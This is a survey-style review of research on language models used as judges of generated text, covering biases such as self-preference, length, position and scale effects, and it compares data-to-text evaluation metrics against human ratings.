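A controlled test changes one property of a text or prompt and checks whether the judge's score changes when it shouldn't. For example, researchers can lengthen an answer or reverse the rating scale. They can't test self-preference, a judge's bias toward its own texts, this way because two models would have to write the same text. Instead, they compare the judge's scores for its own texts with its scores for other models' texts that humans rated equally good.

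### Length, order and citations

Early studies of LLM judges found that they favoured long answers. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) tested this by lengthening one of two answers and measuring how often judges still chose the better one. The 2026 judges had a median accuracy of 0.97 before the change, 0.98 when the worse answer was lengthened and 0.85 when the better answer was lengthened, so they tended to penalise added length. Some of the drop to 0.85 may be justified, since padding can make a good answer worse.

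Adding a citation had a much larger effect. The judges' accuracy rose from 0.67 to 0.89 when the worse answer had the citation, and fell to 0.31 when the better answer had it. The citation apparently made the judges less likely to choose an answer.

The order of the answers can affect a judge's verdict more than their length does. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports a length effect below 0.011 but a position bias above 0.10 in two judges in commercial use. Both judges gave almost the same results when the test was repeated (reliability above 0.95). A common remedy for position bias is to show the judge each pair in both orders and count it as a tie if the verdict changes.

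### Measuring self-preference

In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported that language models could recognise their own texts and rated them higher than other models' texts, and they linked the two tendencies. But *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) points out that a judge may also give its own texts higher scores because they are better. Comparing the judge's scores with human ratings of the same texts doesn't solve this problem by itself, because some judges are lenient towards all models' texts.

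Spiliopoulou and colleagues handle both problems with a regression model:

judge's score = α + δ + β × S + γ × own + λ × family + η + ε

S is the average human score for the text. "Own" is 1 if the judge's model wrote the text and 0 otherwise, and "family" is 1 if a different model from the same family wrote it. The coefficient γ measures self-preference, and λ measures favouritism towards related models. The other terms represent a constant (α), the judge's general leniency (δ), how strongly its scores follow human scores (β), differences between the qualities being rated (η) and random error (ε).

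The paper illustrates the model with β = 0.8 and γ = 0.25, omitting the other terms. The table applies these values to a judge comparing its own text with another model's text of quality 0.5.

| Quality of the judge's own text | Score for its own text | Score for the other text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.49 |

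The bias is 0.25 in every row, but the scores alone show it correctly only when the two texts are equally good.

Nine models each answered 596 question-answering and summarisation prompts, producing 5,364 texts. Three trained annotators rated every text on six qualities, including faithfulness and completeness. The same nine models also served as judges.

GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own texts. Claude 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet showed almost no such bias, and Llama 3 8B underrated its own texts. The GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families, while the Llama and Mistral judges did not. These biases were small, around 0.02 on a scale with a maximum of 1, but most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1. A bias of 0.02 was about as large as the difference in score between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it could decide which of them ranked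 higher.

The estimates depend on how well the human scores measure quality. The annotators' agreement was only 0.28 on Krippendorff's α, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If α is treated as the reliability of one rater, the average of three has a reliability of about 3 × 0.28 / (1 + 2 × 0.28) = 0.54. The regression would then remove only about half of a real difference in quality. If a judge's own texts were 0.04 better than the others, nearly 0.02 of that difference could appear as self-preference. This calculation may be too pessimistic, because α can be low when nearly all ratings are high, and all three annotators gave the same rating in 81% of cases.

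The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still showed self-preference when Spiliopoulou and colleagues replaced the human scores with scores from judges in another model family. Controlling for text length hardly changed the estimates. Judges gave longer texts higher scores, but this relationship effectively disappeared once the regression included human scores.

### Why a judge may overrate its own text

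Unmeasured differences in quality probably don't explain all of the favouritism, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet also overrated Claude 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet, which were weaker models.

A judge may prefer its own text because it recognises it, but it may simply give higher scores to text to which its model assigns high probability, whoever wrote it. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites work that links self-preference to this familiarity. Familiarity would explain why judges favour related models, which probably learned from similar data. However, a judge could also recognise the style of its model family, so family bias alone doesn't separate the two explanations. A better test would compare texts that are equally probable under the judge's model but have different authors.

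Familiarity can't be the only influence on a judge's scores. A model's own text should be familiar to it, yet Llama 3 8B underrated its own text. It did so most clearly on faithfulness, where human raters saw little difference between the models.

A judge may also accept its own mistakes because it makes the same mistake while judging. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, found that judges accepted their own wrong answers more often than other models'. But a judge's own wrong answers are all to questions it found difficult, while other models' wrong answers include some to questions the judge could answer. The judge would therefore accept more of its own errors even if it had no preference for its own writing. This explanation would also fit the results of Spiliopoulou and colleagues, who found unusually high self-preference for factual correctness in the GPT models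 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

If shared mistakes are the cause, a correct reference should help. Krumdick and colleagues found that it reduced judges' overall error rates and the difference in error rates between a judge's own answers and other models' answers. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) reports no significant self-preference among judges that had references.

Self-preference doesn't occur in every setting. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, looked for it in ratings of health advice in three Indian languages. They compared how judges from the same model family as the writer rated each answer with how people and other judges rated it. The difference was at most 0.035 standard deviations, well within the range expected by chance.

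### Wrong answers accepted without a reference

Krumdick and colleagues also tested how well judges detect wrong answers. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from the MT-Bench benchmark. Six language models answered all 200 questions, and people marked each response as correct or incorrect. Five of the models then judged the responses with no reference, with their own answer as the reference, or with a correct human-written answer as the reference.

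The table shows the judge's agreement with people, measured by Cohen's κ, which is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). It separates questions the judge model had itself answered correctly from those it had answered wrongly.

| Judge | Answered correctly: no reference | Answered correctly: human reference | Answered wrongly: no reference | Answered wrongly: own answer as reference | Answered wrongly: human reference |
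|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

Without a reference, the judges were little better than chance on questions they couldn't answer. A human reference greatly improved agreement on the same questions, and Qwen 2.5 7B with a reference did better than the much stronger GPT-4o without one. The improvement may be somewhat exaggerated, because the annotators of the finance questions had seen the same reference answers.

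Comparisons between the two groups of questions are less reliable, because κ depends on the mix of correct and incorrect responses, which probably differs between the groups. For example, when given a human reference, GPT-4o agreed with people more on the questions it had answered wrongly.

A reference written by a model can also help a judge if it is correct. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the five judges' agreement with people was 0.69 with human references and 0.61 with GPT-4o's answers, which people had checked. Agreement was 0.46 without a reference and 0.21 with references that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. Wrong references also occur in practice, since GPT-4 wrote the 40 MT-Bench reference answers and 15 of them were wrong or contained invalid reasoning.

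These judges are old, but the problem has persisted. In *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, Kranti and Vajjala (July 2026) reported that judges gave too much credit to wrong answers in three languages. Adding a reference changed up to 85% of the correct/incorrect decisions in some settings, though typically fewer. In the subset that people checked, the changes generally agreed with human judgments.

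Leniency also affects ratings on a scale. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judges on responses to 5,000 prompts. The judges' scores clustered near the top of the scale and changed between runs. Such scores make it hard to choose the best of several candidates, because many get the same high rating. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, found a similar upward bias when language models rated the relevance of search results.

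*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) compares judges on 500 question–answer pairs using balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct answers the judge accepts and the share of incorrect answers it rejects. Judges scored 0.645 with no supporting information, 0.852 with the relevant background knowledge and 0.919 with a reference answer. The last score is high partly because correct answers often repeat the reference, which makes them easy to recognise. But a reference can do harm when many different outputs are acceptable. On summaries, it made the judge flag more correct sentences as errors, although the increase was statistically significant under only one of two scoring methods.

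Data-to-text generation resembles the condition with background knowledge, because the judge has the input triples. We therefore shouldn't expect the very low agreement that Krumdick and colleagues found in their test, and a reference adds less.

The judge must use the information in the prompt even when it contradicts what the judge learned in training. When Lee et al. (2026) replaced the correct names in reference answers with wrong ones and told judges to grade by the reference, the scores became much less reliable. Altered triples, such as the one that gives Lady Gaga's birth year as 1961, could make scores unreliable in the same way.

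### Rating scales and preferred numbers

A judge's score can also depend on how the scale is numbered. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, had seven judges rate texts on a normal scale and again on a reversed one, where 1, not 5, meant "excellent". They converted each reversed score s back with 6 − s, so the two scores should match if a judge follows the descriptions.

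Some judges give different scores even when nothing changes, so Kim and colleagues also ran the normal scale twice. They subtracted the agreement between the normal and reversed scales from the agreement between the two normal runs. These are five of the judges on SummEval, the dataset of rated news summaries:

| Judge | Same score on two normal runs | Same score on normal and reversed scales | Difference |
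|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.17 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.04 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.03 |

Reversing the scale affected Gemma 4 four times as much as GPT-5.4. The two look equally robust in the middle column, but Gemma 4 almost always repeated its scores when the scale stayed the same, so more of its changes came from the reversal. Across five datasets, the difference between keeping and reversing the scale was above 0.02 in 30 of 35 combinations of judge and dataset. A larger model didn't necessarily help, as Qwen3.5 122B did worse than the 27B version on four of the five datasets.

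This doesn't show that scores on the normal scale are wrong, because a judge may make mistakes only when a prompt breaks the usual convention that higher numbers mean better quality. People might make these mistakes too, but the experiment didn't test people.

Kim and colleagues suggest averaging the scores from the normal and reversed scales. If a judge gives a text a 4 on the normal scale and a 3 on the reversed one, the final score is (4 + 3) / 2 = 3.5. They report that averaging makes the result less dependent on the choice of scale without reducing agreement with people, but it requires a second scoring run.

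Some judges also produce certain numbers too often, whatever the text. Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026), in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, measured this by asking models for random numbers from the rating scale. An unbiased model would give each of five numbers a probability of 0.2. Their correction for a number y is

B(y) = log U(y) − log P(y)

where U(y) is the equal probability and P(y) is the model's average probability for that number. They multiply B(y) by a strength λ, chosen on separate rated examples, and add it to the model's raw score for y before converting the raw scores to probabilities. If a model chooses 4 with a probability of 0.4, B is log(0.2/0.4). With λ at 1, this halves the weight of a 4 in later ratings. In one version, the request for a random number also contains the instructions for the rating task.

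Asato and colleagues tested this version on five small open judges. For the coherence of summaries, it raised the average Spearman correlation with human ratings from 0.34 to 0.38 and lowered the mean squared error from 2.15 to 1.02. About two thirds of the reduction in error came from one judge, Llama 3.1 8B. For the helpfulness of chat responses, the correlation rose only from 0.130 to 0.138. An older correction, which measures the model's bias on an empty input such as "N/A", reached 0.156. This version is therefore useful mainly for judges with a strong number bias, and it needs some human ratings to set λ.

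### Consistency and agreement among judges

A judge can be consistent and still disagree with people. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small local models score 300 responses three times each, from 0 to 100. Nine people scored the same responses.

| Judge | Same score all three times | Correlation with people | Average excess over human scores |
|---|---|---|---|
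| Llama 3 8B | 97.3% | 0.275 | 23.0 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92.3% | 0.340 | 9.5 points |

The two judges' scores correlated more strongly with each other (0.531) than either judge's scores did with human ratings. Noise in the human ratings probably doesn't explain this, because the average correlation between two annotators was 0.967. That is unusually high for ratings of open-ended text, and all the responses came from GPT-2, a very weak model, so the exact figures may not apply to better judges or systems. They do show that repeating a prompt does not test accuracy.

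Judges can agree with each other because they detect the same quality or because they make the same errors. Suppose quality has a variance of 1, and each judge's score adds only its own random error, also with a variance of 1. Two judges' scores then correlate at 0.5 with each other and at 0.71 with quality. Now suppose all judges also share an error with a variance of 1, and each judge's own error has a variance of 2. Their scores still correlate at 0.5 with each other, but their correlation with quality falls to 0.5.

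*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) warns that simple percentages of agreement are inflated when one label dominates. For example, two judges that independently label 95% of texts "safe" would agree on 90.5% of them by chance.

Mukherjee and colleagues therefore compared agreement among judges, among people, and between judges and people. Five judges and three people rated the same 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. Of the three qualities they rated, "task quality" had verifiable requirements, and the researchers classed the other two as subjective. The table gives average correlations between pairs of raters.

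| Quality | Two judges | Two people | A judge and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Hallucinations | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.24 |

On linguistic acceptability, judges agreed with each other as much as people did, but their agreement with people was only 58% as high. An evaluator who looked only at agreement among judges would have missed this gap. The gap was much smaller for task quality, which is verifiable, but one verifiable criterion isn't enough to show that judges do well on all of them. The gap also varied widely by language and almost disappeared in Telugu.

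A fair comparison measures judges and people against the same target. Averaging several human ratings removes some of their random error, which makes the average easier to match than one person's ratings. When Mukherjee and colleagues used the average of all three raters, the judges' correlation with people on task quality rose from 0.42 to 0.52, which would have put the judges above the human figure of 0.47. To keep the target the same, they set aside one person at a time and compared both that person and the judges with the average of the other two.

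They report the results as angles, where the angle is arccos |r|. A correlation of 1 gives 0° and a correlation of 0 gives 90°. Converted back to approximate correlations, the results are:

| Quality | One judge | Average of five judges | One person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| Hallucinations | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.44 |

### Panels of judges

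Averaging five judges helped on all three qualities, but the panel beat a single person only on task quality. If all judges have a correlation of r₁ with the human target and ρ with each other, an average of k judges has a correlation of

r_k = r₁ × √(k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ))

This formula predicts 0.62, 0.36 and 0.42 for five judges, close to the measured values. As k grows, r_k approaches r₁/√ρ, because averaging removes the judges' separate errors but not the ones they share.

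Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that no panel of these judges, however large, would reach the level of one person on the two subjective qualities. That conclusion depends on their extrapolation from five judges, which assumes that each extra judge adds about 60% as much as the previous one. Under the formula above, the gains shrink more slowly, and the limits are 0.42 for linguistic acceptability and 0.49 for hallucinations, roughly at or above the level of one person. But a real panel can't keep adding equally independent judges, and one person is a low standard when people agree with each other so little.

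Other results on panels are mixed. *Reference-Guided Verdict* reports that three judges given references agreed with people at a κ of 0.79, higher than smaller combinations did. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites a study in which a panel of small judges from different families agreed with human ratings more closely than one large judge did.

By contrast, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that the median of three LLM judges never beat the best single judge and was up to 12.8 percentage points less accurate. The comparison favours the single judge, because the researchers picked the best one using the same data. But the judges also shared many errors. On 92 verdicts that a specialised decision model got wrong in HealthBench, a test of health advice, the three judges gave the same wrong answer 55.8% of the time, compared with the 27.5% expected if their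 errors were independent.

Mixing model families may reduce self-preference, since a judge that favours its own family has only part of the vote, but it doesn't guarantee independent errors. In Mukherjee and colleagues' health data, the two judges in each of the three pairs with the most similar scores came from different companies.

### Prompts and human-rated examples

In *Exploring the features used for summary evaluation by Human and GPT*, Sadeghi, Milios and Rudzicz (2025) found that GPT judges agreed better with people when the prompt named the text features that correlated with human ratings.

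When Mukherjee and colleagues added human-rated examples to the prompt on their health data, the average correlation with human ratings for three open models rose from 0.081 to 0.122. One of these models reached 0.184 when they also trained it on human ratings beforehand, compared with 0.123 for GPT-5.5. Rescaling a trained judge's scores to match human ratings didn't produce the same gain. Even the best correlation was low, but the dataset didn't identify individual raters, so there was no human benchmark to compare it with.

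Human ratings can also correct a judge's scores after the fact. Spiliopoulou and colleagues suggest estimating the judge's self-preference on a human-rated sample and subtracting it from later scores. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction method can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

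## Data-to-text metrics checked against human ratings

Most of the evidence on bias so far comes from translation, summarisation and chat. Data-to-text generation is in some ways a harder test. The input is a table or a set of triples, so it must be converted to text before a metric built to compare two texts can use it. Small errors also matter more. "Chopin was born in Poland in 1801" shares six of its seven words with the correct sentence and reads just as well, but one of its two facts, the year, is wrong. Many references don't match the data, which makes them less useful for catching such errors.

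### Divergent references and PARENT

Dhingra and colleagues measured this mismatch for WikiBio in *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation*. To address it, they proposed PARENT, a metric that compares the output with both the reference and the table.

PARENT's precision counts a short word sequence in the output as correct if the reference contains it. Otherwise the sequence gets partial credit, w, which is the share of its words that occur in the table. Recall has two parts. R_ref is the share of the reference's sequences that the output repeats, with each sequence weighted by w, so an output loses nothing by leaving out a phrase that the table doesn't support. R_table is the share of the table's values that the output states. The two combine as

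recall = R_ref^(1 − λ) × R_table^λ

where λ sets the weight of the table. The final score is the F1 of precision and recall.

Suppose the reference for the two Chopin triples is the faulty "The composer Chopin was born in 1810." Counting only single words and setting λ to 0.5 gives these scores:

| Output | Share of words in the reference | PARENT precision | PARENT recall | PARENT F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
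| Chopin was born in Poland in 1810. | 5/7 | 6/7 | 1 | 0.92 |
| The composer Chopin was born in 1810. | 7/7 | 7/7 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Chopin was born in Poland in 1801. | 4/7 | 5/7 | 0.50 | 0.59 |

PARENT scores the correct sentence higher than the copy of the reference, whereas plain word overlap ranks them the other way round. This improvement comes entirely from recall. The word "composer" still gets full credit in precision because the reference contains it, so PARENT doesn't penalise an addition that the output shares with a faulty reference. The wrong year lowers the score a lot here only because the input has two facts. In a table with twenty rows, it would change the score far less.

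### Data-QuestEval on two datasets

Data-QuestEval evaluates text without a reference by generating questions from both the data and the output and comparing the answers. In 2021, Rebuffel and colleagues tested it against human ratings from two datasets. The WebNLG ratings covered 2,000 English outputs from ten systems, scored on a three-point scale, and the WikiBio ratings covered three systems' outputs for 200 tables. The table gives Pearson correlations with the human ratings. "Semantics" is the rating of whether the text correctly represents the data.

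| Metric | Uses a reference | WebNLG fluency | WebNLG grammar | WebNLG semantics | WikiBio semantics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Yes | 0.410 | 0.418 | 0.514 | 0.081 |
| PARENT | Yes, with the data | 0.473 | 0.503 | 0.640 | 0.095 |
| BERTScore | Yes | 0.585 | 0.638 | 0.608 | 0.081 |
| GPT-2 perplexity | No | 0.494 | 0.561 | 0.487 | 0.070 |
| QuestEval on the reference | Yes | 0.550 | 0.599 | 0.710 | 0.152 |
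| Data-QuestEval | No | 0.576 | 0.604 | **0.735** | **0.182** |

Data-QuestEval correlated best with human ratings of semantics on both datasets. BERTScore correlated slightly better with the fluency and grammar ratings on WebNLG, which Data-QuestEval isn't meant to measure.

On WikiBio, however, Data-QuestEval's correlation for semantics was a quarter as high. It was the only statistically significant correlation in that column, but even with 200 independent ratings, its 95% confidence interval would be about 0.04 to 0.31. Its lead over the version that uses the reference could easily be due to chance.

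Rebuffel and colleagues point to WikiBio's noisy references and to its tables, which are about ten times larger than WebNLG's inputs. The references can't be the whole explanation, because perplexity doesn't use them and fell just as steeply. Something that affects all the metrics must also have changed.

One candidate is the choice of systems. The three WikiBio systems were recent, and their fluency was close to that of people, so there was less variation for any metric to detect. If a metric's random error stays the same while the spread in quality shrinks to a fraction k, a correlation of r falls to

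k × r / √(1 − r² + k² × r²)

For 0.735 to fall to 0.182, k would have to be about 0.17, meaning that the WikiBio outputs varied only about a sixth as much in semantic accuracy as the WebNLG outputs. That seems unlikely, so larger tables, weaker question generation or noisier human ratings probably contributed.

The perplexity row also casts some doubt on the high WebNLG figures. GPT-2 perplexity measures fluency from the output alone, yet it correlated at 0.487 with ratings of semantics. Among the WebNLG systems, fluent texts also tended to be accurate, so a metric could do fairly well without checking facts. Measuring fluency no longer helps in this way when all systems write fluently, as current ones generally do. The WikiBio result may therefore be the better guide to how these metrics would perform on similar systems today.

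Even when trained on restaurant descriptions, Data-QuestEval had a correlation of 0.715 with human ratings of semantics on WebNLG, though its correlation of 0.158 on WikiBio was not significant.

### Omissions and additions in several languages

Soto Martinez and colleagues used human ratings from three WebNLG competitions to compare their multilingual metric, which predicts precision and recall, with Data-QuestEval and FactSpotter. They also included Dušek and Kasner's entailment method, run with a multilingual model that had not been trained on triples.

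The differences in English were small. For single outputs, the Spearman correlations with the 2017 ratings of semantics were 0.65 for Data-QuestEval, 0.69 for entailment, 0.71 for FactSpotter and 0.73 for the best version of the new metric, which used a separate model for each language.

Later competitions had separate ratings for unsupported or incorrect content and for missing content. Each cell below gives the correlation for unsupported or incorrect content first, then the correlation for missing content. A dash means the correlation was not statistically significant.

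| Language and year | Data-QuestEval | FactSpotter | Entailment | Multilingual metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, 2020 | 0.37 / 0.32 | 0.35 / 0.45 | 0.28 / 0.43 | **0.44 / 0.47** |
| Irish, 2023 | 0.11 / 0.09 | – / 0.13 | 0.14 / 0.22 | **0.21 / 0.37** |
| Maltese, 2023 | 0.14 / 0.10 | 0.13 / 0.17 | 0.20 / 0.37 | **0.30 / 0.43** |
| Russian, 2023 | – / – | – / – | 0.17 / 0.28 | **0.25 / 0.33** |
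| Welsh, 2023 | – / 0.11 | – / 0.18 | 0.13 / 0.24 | **0.21 / 0.34** |

Data-QuestEval and FactSpotter were trained only on English, so their failure in Russian is unsurprising. The entailment model is a fairer comparison outside English, and the gains over it are modest. The correlations for 2023 are low partly because the raters gave only yes/no answers, which don't distinguish one extra fact from five.

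All the metrics except Data-QuestEval detected omissions more easily than unsupported content. FactSpotter doesn't check for additions, yet its system-level correlation with the 2020 English relevance ratings was 0.98. Those ratings measure whether the text keeps to the properties in the data. Systems that left out facts apparently also tended to add unsupported ones, so a metric for omissions could rank systems by their additions. It would fail on a system that covered every triple but also added unsupported facts.

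Soto Martinez and colleagues also collected new ratings of precision and recall for 50 texts in each of four languages. The metric's correlations with these ratings were higher, for example 0.68 for precision and 0.63 for recall in English. But they chose the texts to give an even spread of the metric's scores, and a wider spread tends to raise correlations.

Some human ratings in this set look wrong. The Russian sentence for (11 Diagonal Street, location, South Africa) was correct, and the metric gave it 1.00 for both precision and recall, but the two Russian raters gave it an average of 0.12. Their scale ran from "none" and "few" to "all", so one of them may have chosen "few" because the input had only one fact. An evaluator who assumed the human score was correct would count this as one of the metric's worst failures.

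### Trained metrics compared with prompted judges

In 2026, Efimov-Zhang and colleagues reused the 50 English texts after removing some invalid ratings. The Qwen3 8B version of their XQDT metric had a correlation of 0.90 with the human F1 scores. GPT-5.1 as a prompted judge reached 0.79, the entailment method 0.73, the multilingual metric 0.71 and Data-QuestEval 0.63. Three prompted open models with 27 to 70 billion parameters reached 0.33 to 0.36. FactSpotter, which predicts only recall, had a correlation of 0.87 with the human recall scores.

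XQDT's lead is less secure than it looks, because the version built on the larger Qwen3 14B reached only 0.70. On the much larger set of 2020 WebNLG ratings, Data-QuestEval, the multilingual metric, the entailment method, GPT-5.1 and the best XQDT version all scored between 0.62 and 0.65 on single texts. Soto Martinez and colleagues had reported 0.37 for Data-QuestEval and 0.50 for their own metric on ratings from the same competition. The two papers must have processed the ratings differently, so it's safer to compare metrics within one paper.

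A test on restaurant descriptions from the E2E dataset shows which errors each method missed or wrongly reported. People had labelled the texts as correct, missing information or containing added information. The table gives each method's F1 score, in percent, for detecting each label.

| Method | Correct | Missing | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 89.4 | **77.5** | **31.8** |
| XQDT (Qwen3 8B) | 89.4 | 75.7 | 23.3 |
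| Data-QuestEval | 81.5 | 20.8 | 6.3 |
| FactSpotter | 30.1 | 44.2 | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B as judge | 61.6 | 49.2 | 9.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B as judge | 0.0 | 40.1 | 7.0 |

The simplest method, from 2020, did best overall. Efimov-Zhang and colleagues attribute this partly to its handwritten templates, which suit a dataset with only seven properties.

The open judges failed mostly by reporting errors that weren't there. Gemma 3 found 93% of the texts with additions, but only 3.6% of the texts it flagged for additions had that label. It didn't classify any correct text as correct. Unreliable labels are part of the reason, since the human annotators' agreement on additions was barely above chance (Krippendorff's α = 0.104).

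XQDT and GPT-5.1 were closer on naturally noisy data, machine-written texts for Wikidata triples, where their F1 scores for detecting individual errors were 68.9% and 68.1%. GPT-5.1 found more of the errors (86.5% against 74.1%), but a larger share of its reports were false. The annotators had started from XQDT's list of errors and added any it had missed, which may have favoured XQDT.

### Error marking by people and GPT-4

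Kasner and Dušek (2024), in *Beyond Traditional Benchmarks*, used no references. They built QUINTD, a tool that downloads new structured data in five domains: weather, phones, ice hockey, health statistics and Wikidata entries. GPT-3.5 and three open 7-billion-parameter models each wrote a text for each of 500 inputs, which gave 2,000 outputs. A hundred crowdworkers marked errors word by word in 20 outputs each, and GPT-4 marked errors under similar instructions. Both assigned each error to one of four categories.

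GPT-4 found errors in more of the open models' outputs (89–94%, depending on the model) than people did (76–86%). The categories differed even more. These are average errors per output:

| Writer | Contradicts the data: people / GPT-4 | Can't be checked: people / GPT-4 | All errors: people / GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 1.57 / 2.79 | 1.25 / 0.91 | 3.18 / 3.90 |
| Mistral | 2.03 / 3.23 | 1.12 / 0.54 | 3.85 / 4.12 |
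| Zephyr | 1.44 / 2.84 | 0.77 / 0.40 | 2.58 / 3.58 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.65 / 1.76 | 0.49 / 0.38 | 1.39 / 2.42 |

For every writer, GPT-4 marked more contradictions than the crowdworkers did, and fewer statements that the data neither supported nor contradicted. Without a checked answer key, we can't tell how many contradictions GPT-4 marked wrongly and how many the crowdworkers missed.

People and GPT-4 each marked about 21% of all words, but they gave the same word the same category in only about 6% of cases. Random marking at the same rates would produce about 2%, so agreement was weak but better than chance. It was stronger for the number of errors per output and strongest for domain averages. Two crowdworkers who marked the same 100 outputs showed the same pattern, which suggests that much of the disagreement over words comes from the task.

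### Span annotations compared with crowdworkers' work

In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with better-prepared annotators and newer models. Crowdworkers who had passed a qualification test marked errors in 1,200 texts about weather, phones and football matches. Six language models' annotations still overlapped little with the crowdworkers'. For example, F1 was 0.18 for Llama 3.3 and 0.23 for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on it.

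Two human annotators' annotations also overlapped little on a subset of the texts. o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 mostly matched or exceeded that level of agreement. The models were also far cheaper. Annotating 1,000 texts cost about $500 with crowdworkers and $3.60 with o3-mini.

About half of the models' annotations in the hand-checked sample were fully correct, a similar share to the crowdworkers'. The models' correct annotations overlapped only 24% with human annotations if the categories had to match, and 51% if they didn't, so low overlap doesn't mean that the models were wrong. The models' sample also included a propaganda task on which all of them struggled, so the share of correct annotations may understate their accuracy on data-to-text.

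The models sometimes reported wind speeds as missing when the data contained them, marked rounded numbers as misleading, or treated subjective phrases such as "long-lasting usage" as factual errors. GPT-4o sometimes marked a phrase as an error even though its explanation stated that the phrase matched the data. The models also often found a real problem but chose the wrong category. Checking only the marked spans can't show how many errors the models missed.

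Language models compare less well with human annotators in translation. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, a 2026 study, measured a span overlap of 0.45 between human annotation rounds on WMT 2025 data, and 0.30 to 0.31 between people and each of four language models. Whether models match human agreement therefore depends on the task and on how well people agree with each other.

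### Human instructions given to language models

In the 2020 WebNLG competition, people rated texts on five qualities from 0 to 100. In *Ask Me Like I'm Human*, Huidrom and Belz (2025) gave Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Command R+ the instructions those raters received, word for word. The models rated texts from 17 sources, including the human references, for 178 inputs.

The average of the three models' scores had a system-level correlation with human ratings of 0.97 for correctness, 0.94 for relevance and 0.93 for data coverage, but only 0.78 for fluency and 0.76 for text structure. Llama 3's correlation for correctness fell from 0.94 with the instructions given to the human raters to 0.25 with a short prompt that didn't define the qualities.

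Four very weak systems account for much of the 0.97 correlation. Human raters gave them 74 to 81 points for correctness and gave all the others more than 88. Without those four, the correlation between the published averages falls to about 0.59. The judges could tell bad systems from good ones, but they were much less reliable at ranking the good ones.

Huidrom and Belz conclude that an LLM is a better choice than a small number of human judges, because individual judges' scores correlated at only 0.68 to 0.69 with the aggregated human ratings. They don't state whether they calculated these correlations on single outputs or on system averages. If they used single outputs, the comparison is unfair, because averaging over 178 outputs removes most of a judge's random error.

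The lower correlation for fluency has a clear pattern. These are average scores for six of the systems:

| System | How it writes | Correctness, people | Fluency, people | Fluency, LLM judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RALI | Rules | 92.1 | 77.8 | 94.9 |
| DANGNT-SGU | Templates | 92.5 | 78.6 | 93.3 |
| FORGe 2017 | Rules | 90.1 | 80.9 | 95.1 |
| FORGe 2020 | Rules | 92.3 | 82.6 | 95.8 |
| Amazon AI | Neural model | 93.5 | 90.3 | 95.6 |
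| NILC | Neural model | 76.7 | 74.9 | 77.2 |

Human raters found the rule-based and template-based texts accurate but stiff, while the LLM judges rated them about as fluent as the best neural system's texts. The judges gave all five scores in response to a single prompt, so the texts' accuracy may have raised their fluency scores.

The second dataset, RotoWire, consists of basketball statistics and match reports. Two research teams had repeated the same human evaluation of five systems on this dataset, and their coherence results had a correlation of −0.59. A majority vote of three LLM judges correlated almost perfectly with one team's results (0.99) and negatively with the other's (−0.63). Huidrom and Belz suggest using LLMs as a sanity check when human evaluations conflict.

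With only five systems, a single system can determine the result. The first team ranked the template system first for coherence, and the second ranked it last. Without that system, the two teams' scores correlate at about 0.71, so they disagree mainly about template text. An LLM judge can settle the disagreement only if it has no bias for or against such text, and the WebNLG scores give reason to doubt that it is unbiased.

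### Two judges and a human check

In August 2026, Song and colleagues returned to the five QUINTD domains and had GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro mark errors in the outputs of 14 models. The two judges' error counts correlated at 0.666 on single outputs and 0.955 on system averages. These figures measure how well the judges agree with each other, not with human raters.

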